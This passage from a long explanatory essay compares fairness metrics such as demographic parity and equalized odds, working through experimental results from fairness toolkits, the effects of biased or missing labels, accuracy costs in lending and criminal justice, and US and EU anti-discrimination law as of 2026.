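Cruz and Hardt didn't test adversarial debiasing, demographic parity, images or text. Later papers have not overturned their result or repeated it at the same scale. In 2026, Boubekraoui and colleagues found that post-processing performed worse than constrained training, but they studied labels with more than two values. *BiasGuard* (2025) reports that its correction for models already in use produced smaller equalized odds gaps than group thresholds in all five experiments, but improved the ratio of selection rates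 in only three. On law school data compared by sex, the correction brought true positive rates within 0.4 points of each other and false positive rates within 3.6, with 90.1 percent accuracy. For binary predictions from tabular data, group thresholds on a strong model remain the baseline that other methods need to outperform.

Adversarial methods have a weaker record under this metric, as Xu's tests with very small permitted gaps showed. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found another drawback by measuring results for the advantaged group. On average across its experiments, adversarial debiasing lowered that group's true positive rate (TPR) from 0.704 to 0.654 and left its false positive rate (FPR) at 0.334. Reweighing lowered the TPR to 0.646 and the FPR to 0.291. The model's ability to distinguish positives from negatives in this group, measured as TPR − FPR, therefore fell from 0.370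 to 0.320 with adversarial debiasing, but only to 0.355 with reweighing.

### How much do results vary between runs?

Even without mitigation, gaps vary from one data split to another. In the ten splits behind the penalty results, the ordinary network's true positive rate gap on Adult averaged 8.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2. On COMPAS, the gap by race averaged 19.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A method that appears to cut a gap from 8 points to 5 in a single run may therefore have had no effect.

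Published error figures don't always show how stable an adversary is. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* labels its ± values as standard deviations over three random seeds, but it lists TabPFN's parity gap as 0.121 ± 0.12, a spread far too large to come from the seed. The spread probably reflects differences between the 120 tasks, so the table doesn't show the adversary's stability.

In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) trained each method 100 times on 600 images, each showing either a green cross or a violet square. In the test images, colour and shape were unrelated. The network had to predict one of the two properties without relying on the other, which served as the protected attribute. The table gives average accuracy on the test images.

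| Method | Predicting shape | Predicting colour |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.819 | 0.791 |
| Adversary without the label | 0.736 | 0.837 |
| Adversary with the label | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| HSIC penalty without the label | 0.744 | 0.590 |
| HSIC penalty given the label | 0.846 | 0.868 |

The standard errors of these averages over 100 runs are 0.011 to 0.021, so the standard deviation of a single run is ten times as large, or 0.11 to 0.21. A researcher who trained each adversary only once to predict shape would therefore learn almost nothing about which was better.

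The averages also show that factors other than the adversary's input matter. In theory, conditioning on the label should work better here. A network that looks only at shape will call the green training images crosses, so its predictions depend on colour overall, but not among images with the same label. A parity penalty therefore punishes this network even though it ignores colour. As expected, the HSIC penalty did much better when given the label. But giving the adversary the label made little difference when predicting shape and lowered accuracy by 9 points when predicting colour.

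Reimers and colleagues also used photographs of cats and dogs, controlling how strongly fur colour predicted the animal. Classifiers trained with the HSIC penalty were again more accurate when the penalty was conditioned on the label, by up to 4 points, in all ten biased versions of the training data.

### What a significance test adds

A gap measures the size of a difference in one sample. A significance test estimates how often a sample of that size would show a difference at least that large if none existed in the population. Suppose a model selects 50 percent of one group and 52 percent of another. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. With 50,000 in each group, it would do so less than once in a billion samples. The gap is 2 points in both cases, and the test shows only whether there is enough data to distinguish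 it from zero.

Tests of independence can also detect differences that a gap misses, because they can compare whole distributions of scores instead of rates at one threshold. Reimers and colleagues applied three such tests to every trained network. For each test, they counted a network as fair if the test found no dependence at the 0.01 level, so a perfectly fair network would fail about one time in 100.

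When the networks predicted shape, no method passed any test more than 4 times in 100, and the most accurate method never passed. When they predicted colour, the network without any mitigation passed each test 99 or 100 times, so passing was no evidence that a mitigation method had worked. One adversarial method passed the partial correlation test, which detects only linear relationships, all 100 times but never passed the two more general tests. A report that a model "passed an independence test" therefore means little without the name of the test, the sample size and the result for an untreated model.

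Equalized odds implies demographic parity in these tests because the label and protected attribute are unrelated in the test images. Reimers and colleagues treat the two as the same condition for that reason, but a model can still satisfy parity without satisfying equalized odds, as the bank's second model showed.

### Fairlearn's parity examples

Fairlearn is an open-source Python toolkit whose adversarial method follows Zhang and colleagues. The user chooses the fairness metric, and the toolkit sets the adversary's inputs to match. Its *Adversarial Mitigation* guide trains a model for demographic parity on the Adult dataset twice, first with basic settings and then with tuning.

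The guide reports selection rates of 97.9 percent for women and 48.5 percent for men in the first run. The code takes the first label in the data as the positive class, which must be low income here. The model was right about 90.6 percent of the women, which would be impossible if it had predicted high income for 97.9 percent of them, since only about 11 percent are high earners. The table restates the results as predictions of high income.

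| | Women, untuned | Men, untuned | Women, tuned | Men, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted high earners | 2.1% | 51.5% | 25.7% | 12.9% |
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 72.3% | 82.3% | 78.9% |

The untuned model widens the disparity it is meant to reduce, with a parity gap of 49.4 points, nearly three times the 17.2 points of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model. The tuned model's gap is 12.7 points, but in the opposite direction, with women twice as likely as men to be predicted to have a high income. This could happen if the predictor reversed the disparity faster than the adversary could adapt. Overall accuracy was 80.1 percent, compared with about 76 percent for predicting low income for everyone.

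The tuned run increased the adversary weight and reduced the step size as training progressed, and checked the model every 50 steps. It was supposed to stop early once the parity gap fell below 3 points with accuracy above 80 percent, but the final model missed that target. The stopping rule also required a selection rate between 1 and 99 percent, which guards against a model that has no parity gap because it gives everyone the same answer.

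Two details of the example aren't worth copying. It checks progress on the test data, so its final figures are an unreliable measure of performance on new people. Its predictor also ends in a sigmoid layer, although the same guide says the last layer shouldn't have one. Fairlearn recommends a single hidden layer, slow training and frequent checks. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing* page warns that an overly strong adversary may also remove useful information.

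### Which metric does AIF360 enforce?

AIF360, another open-source toolkit, has no setting for the metric in its adversarial method. In the source code, the adversary receives s, sY and s(1 − Y), where s is the sharpened score. These are the inputs Zhang and colleagues used for equalized odds. The documentation instead suggests demographic parity, because it describes an adversary that determines the protected attribute "from the predictions".

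The code uses the same inputs as they did, so it also leaves out the label term, and this omission can push a model towards parity. They countered that drift with a growing adversary weight, but the code keeps the weight fixed at 0.1 unless the user changes it.

*Orange Fairness* (Mervič, 2023) reports such a result from running AIF360's method on the Adult dataset through Orange, a visual data analysis program. Each difference below is the women's rate minus the men's, and the false positive row is calculated from the other figures.

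| | Without debiasing | With debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates, women to men | 0.277 | 1.065 |
| Difference in selection rate | −0.178 | 0.008 |
| Difference in true positive rate | −0.127 | 0.343 |
| Difference in false positive rate | −0.075 | 0.037 |

The debiased model achieved demographic parity almost exactly, but the gap in true positive rates nearly tripled and changed direction. With the base rates, these figures imply that the model found about two thirds of the high-earning women but only one third of the high-earning men. Mervič attributes this result to an implementation that aims for parity. The code doesn't support that explanation, because an adversary with these inputs can detect a 34-point difference in true positive rates. More likely, training ended at a poor solution.

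Judging the method by the wrong metric can mislead users. Someone who wants equalized odds but checks only selection rates would accept Mervič's model as a success, while someone who wants parity could reject a model that did exactly what the code is designed to do, such as Zhang and colleagues' own debiased model. Ranking AIF360's adversary by its parity gap in a benchmark is the same mistake, and readers can infer little from the result about adversaries trained for parity.

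Toolkit documentation doesn't always make clear which fairness metric a method targets. Defrance and colleagues checked 20 methods in five toolkits and could find no stated metric for three, including AIF360's versions of reweighing and the disparate impact remover. They list AIF360's adversarial method as having a documented metric, but its description indicates a different metric from the one in the code.

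In April 2024, Cruz objected on AIF360's *Issues* page that the toolkit wrongly presents the average odds difference as a relaxed form of equalized odds. The measure can be zero even when error rates differ between groups, as in the bank's second model. Users can avoid missing such differences by reporting each group's true and false positive rates separately.

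## What does each metric cost in accuracy, and what if the labels are biased?

On the Adult data, the penalties that brought selection rates close together lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Demographic parity makes some loss unavoidable when base rates differ, while equalized odds requires no loss if prediction is perfect. But accuracy only measures agreement with the recorded label. If the records understate one group's performance, a model can make better decisions even as its measured accuracy falls.

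### The least that parity can cost

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates.

The proof starts within one group. If a model made no mistakes, the group's selection rate would equal its base rate. Each false positive adds one person to those selected and each false negative removes one, so the selection rate can't differ from the base rate by more than the error rate:

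|p − q| ≤ error rate,

where p is the base rate and q the selection rate. Under parity, q is the same in both groups. The distance from p₀ to q plus the distance from q to p₁ is at least the distance from p₀ to p₁, so

error rate of group 0 + error rate of group 1 ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

If the model may keep a parity gap, the minimum falls by the size of that gap.

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women are high earners. Under demographic parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7 percent, so at least one group must have an error rate of nearly 10 percent or more. The effect on overall accuracy depends on which group the errors affect. With perfect information, the most accurate way to reach parity would be to classify every man correctly and select extra women until 31 percent were selected.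 Women make up about a third of the data, so the model would be wrong about 6.4 percent of people.

Real models already make more mistakes than this. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult dataset with an adversary that took the network's last hidden layer as input, and they varied the weight on the adversary.

| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap |
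|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. When many of a model's predictions are close to 50 percent, changing those borderline decisions can move it towards parity with little loss of accuracy. For example, selecting a woman with a 49 percent chance of being a high earner is almost as likely to be right as rejecting her.

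Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points. The bound can't account for the rising errors, though Zhao and Gordon see them as consistent with their theory. With a parity gap of 2.8 points, the bound requires the error rates to add up to at least 16.9 percent, less than half the 36.0 percent observed. The adversary was probably removing information that the predictor could have used without violating parity. The bound will matter more as predictors approach perfect accuracy.

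### The cost of equalized odds

Equalized odds has no such minimum loss of accuracy, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. It reduces accuracy by holding every group to the error rates achievable for the worst-predicted group, so better data on that group would reduce the loss. Demographic parity would reduce accuracy even with perfect data on every group.

Hardt and colleagues compared these costs using their 2003 sample of US credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. The label records whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has more than an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. Lending to a defaulter then costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing a non-defaulter. They calculated the most profitable thresholds for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers under five policies.

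| Policy | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | none, with a separate threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | the same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | equal approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

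Demographic parity cost the lender more than four times as much as equal opportunity. To equalize approval rates, the lender has to approve people whose chance of repaying is well below 82 percent, and each default is expensive. On Adult, where both kinds of mistake count equally, demographic parity caused a much smaller loss.

The two most profitable policies made it much harder for Black non-defaulters to get a loan than for white or Asian ones, while demographic parity put white and Asian non-defaulters at a disadvantage instead. Under equalized odds, the lender approved slightly fewer non-defaulters in every group. The loss from equalized odds also doesn't shrink when the worst-predicted group is small.

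The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. Hardt and colleagues calculated profits from the distribution of scores rather than from a lender's accounts, and the results depend on the 82 percent break-even point. They also chose a broad definition of default to make the differences between policies easier to see. At a typical cut-off score of 620, about 18 percent of people default on some account, but only about 2 percent default on a given new loan.

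### When the recorded label is wrong

Equalized odds and all of these estimates of lost accuracy depend on the label being correct. Suppose a company trains a model on supervisors' ratings to choose staff for promotion. Each of two groups has 100 workers, 50 of whom are good at the job. Supervisors rate all 50 of the good workers in group A = 1 as good, but only 30 in group A = 0, because the other 20 work at a site the supervisors rarely visit. The model uses the site as a feature and learns to treat those 20 like poor performers.

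| Workers | A = 0: number | A = 0: selected | A = 1: number | A = 1: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, rated good | 30 | 24 | 50 | 40 |
| Good, rated poor | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor, rated poor | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

Measured against the ratings, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. The true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups (24 of 30 and 40 of 50), and the false positive rate is 0.20 in both (14 of 70 and 10 of 50). But measured against real performance, the true positive rate is 0.56 in group A = 0 and 0.80 in group A = 1.

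The groups have the same number of good workers, but their selection rates are 38 and 50 percent. An analyst who trusted the ratings would attribute the whole 12-point gap to different base rates, since 0.60 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.12.

Now suppose a second model selects 16 of the 20 overlooked workers, the same proportion as for other good workers, and otherwise makes the same decisions. It selects 50 people from each group. Its accuracy against the ratings is 74 percent, compared with 80 percent for the first model. Against real performance, its accuracy is 80 percent, compared with 74 percent for the first. A company that checked only the ratings would conclude that fairness had reduced accuracy by 6 points, when its decisions had become 6 points more accurate.

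A parity check would flag the first model, but the company wouldn't necessarily replace it with the second. It could instead close the gap by promoting, at random, 12 of the 62 people it had refused in group A = 0. Only about four of those 12 would be good workers. The true positive rate in that group would rise to about 0.65, still below 0.80, and its false positive rate would rise from 0.20 to about 0.35.

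How much label errors distort each metric depends on which labels are wrong. If supervisors overlook good workers at random, the ones they recognize are a fair sample of all good workers, so the measured true positive rate is still correct on average. Equal opportunity can therefore still be measured correctly, but equalized odds cannot, because good workers whom the model is right to select count as false positives if they were rated poor. In the second model, the measured true positive rate in group A = 0 is the correct 0.80, but the false positive rate appears to be 26/70, or 0.37, instead of 0.20. The demographic parity gap is correct in either case.

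### Labels missing for people who were refused

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay, and loan officers approved 90 of them in group A = 1 but only 50 in group A = 0. The lender then tests a new model that approves 90 percent of those the officers approved and 20 percent of those they refused.

| Applicants who would repay | A = 0 | A = 1 |
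|---|---|---|
| Approved by officers, approved by the model | 45 of 50 | 81 of 90 |
| Refused by officers, approved by the model | 10 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| True positive rate the bank can measure | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate among everyone who would repay | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The model appears to satisfy equal opportunity, but the real gap is 28 points. More similar records wouldn't reveal it, because the officers' earlier decisions determine who has a label. Recording refused applicants as defaulters would make the problem worse, because it would mislabel those who would have repaid. The bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

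Criminal justice data have the same problem, since people in custody have little opportunity to be rearrested in the community. Arrests may also be a poor measure of offending.

### The case that fairness costs public safety

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimates this cost for decisions to detain defendants before trial. It treats detention as a trade-off between preventing violent crime and the social and economic costs of holding people. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates generally require different thresholds for different races.

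The study used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The label was rearrest for a violent crime within two years, and the researchers trained their own risk model without race as a feature. Every rule detained 30 percent of defendants, so any difference in estimated crime came from which defendants were detained. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

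| Constraint | Detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

They didn't test full equalized odds. The unconstrained rule detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those with no violent rearrest, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

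Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that applying a single threshold to everyone is also a form of equal treatment, and that unequal error rates are poor evidence of a double standard. Suppose two groups have the same average risk of reoffending, 20 percent. Everyone in the first group has a 20 percent risk, while half of the second has a 5 percent risk and half has a 35 percent risk. A court that detains people above a 30 percent threshold detains nobody from the first group and half of the second. The false positive rate is then zero in the first group and about 41 percent in the second, although the court used the same threshold for both.

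A single threshold can hide discrimination. A court could deliberately ignore information about a favoured group and give all its members the same moderate score, just below the threshold. The scores would still be calibrated, but nobody in that group would be detained.

### The case that the cost is overstated

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that these accuracy losses are measured against arrests, while courts want to know who will commit a violent crime. They cite evidence that US police arrest Black people more readily than white people for similar conduct. If arrest records overstate Black defendants' risk, a fairness constraint may correct the error, and a model that predicts rearrest less accurately does not necessarily predict crime less accurately.

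They trained models on COMPAS data using Fairlearn's grid search, first for demographic parity and then for equalized odds. In the demographic parity experiment, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.5 percent for Black people and from 81.9 to 78.2 percent for others. These figures appear to measure agreement with COMPAS's own risk categories, because the main dataset contains no later arrests. For a further test, they used records of rearrest within two years. The table below is calculated from their counts for 1,244 people. Cells with two values show Black people first, then everyone else.

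| | Ordinary model, parity experiment | Parity model | Ordinary model, equalized odds experiment | Equalized odds model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 35%, 13% | 2%, 1% | 48%, 22% | 25%, 10% |
| Rated high risk among those not rearrested | 18%, 6% | 1%, 0% | 27%, 10% | 8%, 3% |
| Rated low risk among those rearrested | 41%, 69% | 95%, 96% | 24%, 50% | 51%, 72% |
| Overall accuracy on rearrest | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

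Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the results for the two constraints equivalent, but accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points under demographic parity and only 0.6 under equalized odds. Neither model is a good test of its metric. The parity model rated nearly everyone low risk and was only slightly more accurate than rating everyone low risk, which would be right 64.5 percent of the time. It also came close to satisfying equalized odds, because it barely distinguished between people. The equalized odds model still had a 21-point gap between groups in how often it rated rearrested people low risk.

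They never measure accuracy on actual offending, saying there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. Their counts show how much label error their argument would need. The parity model made 103 fewer correct predictions than the ordinary one. Suppose some rearrests of Black people involved no offence. If these wrongful rearrests were spread evenly among the Black people rearrested, 36 percent of the group's rearrests would have to be wrongful for the two models to be equally accurate. Only 32 percent would have to be wrongful to explain the entire difference in rearrest rates between the groups. If the wrongful rearrests all involved people whom only the parity model rated low risk, about 52 of them, or 20 percent, would make the models equally accurate.

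Much of the evidence they cite concerns a different error. For example, Black and white people use marijuana at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. This suggests that more offences by white people go unrecorded. Adding those offences to the data would lower the accuracy of a model that rates nearly everyone low risk.

As further support, they estimate that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12 to 19 percent, other things being equal, and note that this is similar to an 11 percent racial gap in pretrial detention found by other researchers. But the estimate concerns scores rather than errors in arrest records. Their list of variables for that dataset also omits the number of earlier offences, so people who match on the listed variables could have very different criminal records.

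Their argument that several models often have similar accuracy but different disparities is stronger. It doesn't depend on biased labels, and Zhao and Gordon's results on Adult support it, since removing most of the parity gap lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The article also summarizes an earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou of 2019 US mortgage applications. Constrained training reduced the difference in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for others. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants, while the false positive rate rose by 362 percent. But the label was the lender's past decision, so a "false positive" is someone the model approved but the lender had refused, not someone who failed to repay. These figures therefore can't show whether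 the extra loans would lose money.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues have the better design for measuring how parity affects crime, because they hold the number of detentions fixed and use violent rearrest instead of any rearrest. Their estimate still depends on arrest records. If those records overstate the risk of the Black defendants whom parity would release, the true increase in violent crime would be smaller than 9 percent and could be zero. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai explain why this is possible but don't show that it is true. Settling the question would require evidence on how far arrests for violent crime misstate violent offending in each group.

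### What parity assumes in place of trusted labels

An analyst can check parity without true outcomes, as Bargh and colleagues point out, but someone still has to justify making selection rates equal. One factual justification is that the groups have the same true base rate and any recorded difference is an error, which was correct in the promotion example. A moral or political justification is that the difference is real but the decision shouldn't pass it on, perhaps because it results from unequal schooling. A decision-maker who relies on this second justification accepts a real loss of accuracy.

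The factual assumption can also be partly right. Suppose 40 of the 100 workers in group A = 0 are good at the job but only 30 of them are rated as good, and group A = 1 still has 50. If, measured against real performance, a model had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups, its parity gap would be 0.60 × 0.10, or 6 points. Parity would require no gap, which is 6 points too small, and equalized odds measured on the ratings would require a gap of 12 points at the same rates, which is 6 points too large.

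The result also depends on who is being compared. If only the strongest members of one group apply for promotion, requiring equal selection rates among applicants would hold that group's applicants to a higher standard, even if the two groups are equally qualified across the whole workforce.

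## Which metric do anti-discrimination laws measure?

Anti-discrimination rules that specify a numerical measure compare selection rates, so they are closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. But none of the main US or EU rules simply requires equal selection rates. If the rates differ greatly, the employer usually has to justify its selection method, and labels matter mainly at that stage. US federal agencies have been abandoning this approach since 2025, although the statute behind it remains in force.

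### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination in the US. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Supreme Court held that Title VII can prohibit such practices even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination *disparate impact* and intentional discrimination *disparate treatment*. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

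The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability.

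Because the rule uses a ratio, it can disagree with the demographic parity gap about which disparity is worse.

| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 2% | 2 points | 0.50 | yes |
| 51%, 39% | 12 points | 0.76 | yes |
| 70%, 60% | 10 points | 0.86 | no |
| 90%, 75% | 15 points | 0.83 | no |

The last row passes the four-fifths test even though it has the largest gap and the employer rejects the second group 2.5 times as often as the first. In the second row, the model has a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.15 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, its ratio of selection rates still falls below four-fifths.

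The 80 percent threshold is not conclusive in either direction. If 1,000 people from each group applied in the third row, chance would almost never produce a 10-point difference, and the agencies could still find adverse impact if they considered the difference important in practice. Hiring three of ten applicants from one group and five of ten from another gives a ratio of 0.60, but with so few applicants this is weak evidence of adverse impact. The agencies may also disregard a low ratio if special recruiting made a group's applicants unrepresentative of its usual pool.

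Agencies normally look first at the whole selection process. Suppose a model shortlists 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and interviewers then hire ten men and ten women. The model's ratio is 0.67, but the overall ratio is 1, so the agencies would usually not examine the model. Rejected women could still sue over the shortlist, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result is not a defence.

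### Where labels and error rates come in

In a Title VII disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

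The first step needs only selection rates, but the second usually needs labels. Under the Guidelines, an employer can justify a selection method with data showing that it predicts important elements of job performance. Among methods that are "substantially equally valid", the employer should choose the one with the least adverse impact.

The Guidelines come closest to equalized odds in their technical standards, under which a test may be unfair if one group scores lower without performing worse on the job. But the standards set no limit on differences in true or false positive rates. An employer could cite equal error rates as part of its defence, though this wouldn't prevent the case from starting. If selection rates were equal, the agencies would usually not take action, even if the employer had chosen carelessly within one group.

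### The federal turn against disparate impact

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools under the existing Title VII rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal funds, arguing that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

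The most far-reaching step came on June 9, 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office argues that they allow liability for unequal results alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and would change all three steps:

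- The person suing would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The employer would only have to show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar requirements would count as job related unless shown otherwise.
- The alternative would have to work equally well, including in cost. Reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness would favour the employer.

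The last change matters most for bias mitigation. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, an adversary removed most of the demographic parity gap but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Such a model might count as "substantially equally valid" under the Guidelines, but the Office would let an employer reject it as less effective. An employer would find it harder to reject a fairer model with the same accuracy, like those Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe.

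The first change could give error rates a larger role. An employer might attribute a selection gap to unequal base rates that it did not create. A plaintiff could respond with evidence that the model rejects qualified members of one group more often than qualified members of another.

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. The opinion also leaves Title VII unchanged and doesn't end private or state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking selection rates could still lose a private lawsuit.

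The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office wrote its opinion, but the EEOC plans to rescind them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The agency's agenda, summarized in the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and stated that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The 80 percent figure appears in the Guidelines, not in Title VII, so the three-step test would remain without it.

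### New York City and the states

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a published audit of selection rates. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get an *impact ratio*. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

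If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide differences among top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and eight of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit uses no labels and does not measure error rates.

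State laws on AI differ over whether results or intent matter. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using zip codes as a proxy for them. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's bias testing relevant evidence. A Texas law, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems designed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but states that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. None of these three states prescribes a fairness metric.

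### The European Union

EU directives prohibit *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. The directives have no equivalent of the 80 percent line, so courts decide case by case how large the disadvantage must be. Selection rates are an obvious way to show a disadvantage, but the wording could also cover error rates. A woman could argue that a model puts women at a disadvantage if it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, even if it selects women and men at the same overall rate.

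The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article doesn't specify a fairness metric. The technical documentation must report the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used. Accuracy is closer to error rates than to selection rates, but equal accuracy across groups doesn't guarantee equalized odds.

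The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

### May a team use the protected attribute to reduce bias?

A mitigation method can itself create legal risk if it treats people differently by group, and separate thresholds for each group are the clearest case. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests, or otherwise alter the results, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban would apply to an employer that set such thresholds on a hiring test, whether it was aiming for demographic parity or equalized odds.

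Reweighing, constrained training and adversarial debiasing can use the protected attribute only during development, so that the finished model applies one rule to everyone. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers some support for treating this differently from using the attribute to make decisions. New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters outperformed the others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting disparate-impact liability. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model before anyone applies resembles designing a test, while retraining it because of how actual candidates scored, and then rescoring them, is closer to what New Haven did.

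The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, treating even race-neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. A demographic parity penalty based on race closely fits this description because it is meant to bring selection rates together. A team using equalized odds could say it aims to treat equally qualified people alike, but it would still be using race to change who is selected. Keeping race out of the finished model may also make little practical difference, since the model can still adjust for a group through proxies.

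*Ricci* concerned an exam, so how it applies to a debiased model is uncertain. The design argument seems strongest when a team collects better data on a group whose outcomes the model predicts poorly, because this can reduce errors without setting a target for how many people are selected. It is weaker when the team trains the model directly for equal selection rates. Employers also have less federal guidance to rely on since June 30, 2026, when the EEOC withdrew decades-old documents on voluntary affirmative action plans (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*).

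EU law also limits group preferences in individual decisions. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. A lower hiring threshold for women could go further than that rule by favoring a woman over a man with a higher score.

### Rules on collecting the attribute

The law sometimes requires organisations to collect group data and sometimes restricts its collection. Under the Guidelines, US employers should keep records of selection results by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has no records and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact. The EEOC plans to propose removing record-keeping requirements tied to the Guidelines, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*.

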